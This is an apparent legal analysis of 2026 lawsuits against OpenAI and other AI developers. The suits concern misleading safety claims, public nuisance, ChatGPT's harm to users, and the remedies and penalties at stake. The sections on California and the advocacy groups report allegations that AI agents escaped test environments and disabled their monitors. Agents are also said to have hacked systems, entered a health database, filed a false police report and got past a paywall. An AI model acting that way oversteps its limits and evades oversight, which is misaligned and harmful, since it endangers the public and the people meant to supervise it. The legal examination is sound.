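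OpenAI may object that this gets around the legislature's decision to excuse honest and reasonable statements about catastrophic risk. It can cite *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the UCL to attack conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But the state probably has the stronger argument, because excusing a statement from one penalty isn't the same as permitting it, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws.

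An older law like the UCL is also less open to constitutional challenge. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI's challenge to AB 2013, the training-data law, rests on trade secrets as well as free speech. A defendant could try similar arguments against SB 53. They wouldn't help much in a UCL case, because the UCL doesn't require anyone to publish anything, though OpenAI could still contest whether its statements were commercial.

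Penalties could go either way. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and it has named two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so each violation could cost $5,000 in total. The arithmetic then depends on what a court counts:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Total under the UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement | 10 (invented) | $50,000 |
| Each loss of control | 80 (alleged minimum) | $400,000 |
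| Each business customer misled | 50,000 (invented) | $250 million |

Under SB 53, ten false statements could bring penalties of up to $10 million. OpenAI's maximum penalty would therefore be lower under the UCL than under SB 53 if the court counts statements, but much higher if it counts customers.

The orders the state is seeking may matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for such orders.

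The nuisance claim also gives the state a way to win if its deception claim fails. A public nuisance is a condition that harms, or threatens to harm, a considerable number of people, and a company can create one without making any statement. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's list of alleged violations: deficient safety procedures, disregard for public safety, testing a dangerous product without oversight, and misleading statements. Only the last depends on what OpenAI said, so the state could lose on that and still get an order about testing.

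Under this claim, OpenAI's statements are useful mainly as evidence of what it knew. California courts have taken such evidence seriously before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld nuisance liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI would point out that it never promoted escaped agents to anybody. The state also has to prove that the danger of the tests outweighs their social value, which OpenAI will dispute because testing is how a developer finds out what a model can do before releasing it.

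### OpenAI's reply

According to Smalley, OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that all the leading laboratories have recognised. The company also says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing further cases of misaligned behaviour.

The first point is a weak defence to a charge of deception, because a company rarely escapes liability by showing that its competitors did the same. Courts give prosecutors wide discretion over whom to sue. If five restaurants all falsely claim to inspect their kitchens daily, a prosecutor may start with one.

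The point may matter more to what customers understood, because people who know that no laboratory can reliably contain its agents will read less into a word like "secure". It also matters more to whether the testing was unfair or a nuisance, because a judge might ask what precautions were possible. But a problem that every laboratory had identified was presumably foreseeable, and foreseeability is a large part of the state's case. The reply would help OpenAI more if the other laboratories identified the problem only after July.

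OpenAI deserves some credit for its openness, since several of the facts in the complaint come from its own publications, including the report that agents could disable their monitors. Courts may be reluctant to hold later safety improvements against a company, but they usually don't extend that protection to the company's own account of what went wrong. A developer's lawyers may conclude from this case that it should publish less. SB 53 limits that incentive only for the documents and incident reports it requires.

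Bonta's office disputes that OpenAI has been open, saying the company refused to give details of "the full universe of incidents". Whoever is right about the earlier subpoenas, the lawsuit gives the state a new way to get the logs, because each side in a civil case can demand the other's relevant records and question its employees under oath.

### Florida and the eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its suit and those of the eight states that sued in October are about ChatGPT's effect on users.

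The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI companies and also names Sam Altman personally, alleging that he decided which features went into ChatGPT. It relies mainly on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims. According to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, one is fraudulent misrepresentation, based on OpenAI's statements about safety. For that claim, Florida would need to prove knowledge that the statements were false, or something close to it.

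Florida attacks statements of very different strength.

| What OpenAI said, according to Florida | Florida's answer | How it might fare |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI cared more about winning the AI race | Vague, much like BP's claim that safety was its top priority |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | The free version checks nobody's age, and parents get few warnings | Definite enough to test, and parents obviously care |
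| People can trust ChatGPT with managing their healthcare | In one study, people using AI chatbots did no better than when diagnosing themselves | Depends on what the advertisements promised |
| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Chatbots got about 45% of questions on world events wrong | Probably a boast, and the study covered several chatbots |

Florida adds that the advertisements don't warn people that ChatGPT makes mistakes. OpenAI can point to the warning inside ChatGPT, but a notice that people see after signing up may not correct an advertisement that persuaded them to sign up.

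Much of the complaint describes deaths and violence that Florida links to ChatGPT, including suicides and a shooting at Florida State University. These allegations mostly concern how the product behaved, so they support a deception claim only where they contradict something OpenAI had said, such as that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers.

The section on marketing doesn't mention OpenAI's pledge of computing power or say that it shortened its safety tests. Florida does cite the New Yorker investigation that reported the 1–2% figure, but only for a board member's remark about Altman's honesty. Leaving out the pledge makes sense, since Florida has to show what misled consumers, and hardly any parent chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI allocated its computing power. Shortened testing could be more useful to Florida if OpenAI had told parents that it tested a model thoroughly and its records showed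 that it had cut the tests to a few days.

According to the Associated Press, the eight states say that ChatGPT hurts children and deceives adults, for example by giving dangerous medical advice and feigning compassion towards vulnerable people. They rely on consumer protection law. The Associated Press mentions neither the pledge nor shortened tests in describing their claims. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The states can test that reply because it is a statement about present safeguards.

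These suits could help California. If a court holds that "safe for teens" is a factual claim and not a boast, Bonta will cite the ruling to argue that "secure" and "constant" are factual claims too.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI is the only developer in California's case. Four days before the state sued, a group of advocacy organisations filed their own UCL case over the same problem, in the same court, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.

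Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the Hugging Face attack and lists four other incidents. Two involved OpenAI's agents, which allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library and entered an Australian government health database. The other two involved Anthropic's agents. One allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from the state of Georgia.

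Bonta says that OpenAI misled people about the danger, whereas the groups begin by saying that the companies "have been frank" about it. They cite Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and a statement in Anthropic's share filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Such frankness supports a claim that the companies are behaving unfairly by continuing, but it makes a deception claim harder, at least for anyone who says they thought the technology was harmless.

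However, warnings like these wouldn't excuse a specific false statement. A bank that reads about a 25% chance of disaster can't tell from that whether a particular sandbox was connected to the internet on a given day. If Anthropic had told customers that its test environments were sealed, and they weren't, its general warnings would be a poor defence.

Nobody has publicly identified such a statement. Anthropic's safety policy promised measures to keep risks at acceptable levels, which is much vaguer than a promise of constant oversight. Anthropic has since told investors about its models' escapes, so the useful evidence for a claimant would be anything it said about containment before it knew of them. This theory may not cover the police report or the Georgia data. If a customer or employee was using the agent for ordinary work when it acted, a statement about test environments would not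 have applied.

The case against Google or Meta is weaker. The advocacy groups allege that several developers were investigating losses of control, but the incidents they list first involve neither company. To bring a claim like California's, a state would need an incident at Google or Meta, an earlier assurance that the incident contradicted, and customers who saw that assurance. A Google page says that its frontier models undergo "rigorous evaluations", but an escape wouldn't contradict that, because a model can escape from a rigorous evaluation.

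Unlike Bonta, the groups are private claimants, so they must also have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending its own resources to respond to a practice that threatens its existing mission, so long as the spending isn't just preparation for the lawsuit. A charity might qualify if it had already paid staff to help schools deal with AI, but probably not if it hired its first AI specialist to work on the complaint.

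### Where the cases stand

California's claims were still allegations on 17 November, and the court had not ruled on either. A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days from receiving the complaint to answer it or ask the judge to dismiss it, and the parties often agree to extend that deadline, so OpenAI may not formally respond until 2027. Reports of California's suit describe the Florida and October cases as pending, with no ruling or settlement.

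OpenAI will probably argue first that the assurances were too vague to be actionable and that its research practices aren't a nuisance. The judge has to assume that the facts the state alleges are true when ruling on that argument, so the monitoring logs won't matter yet. They would matter if the case survives, but a settlement before then could keep most of them private.
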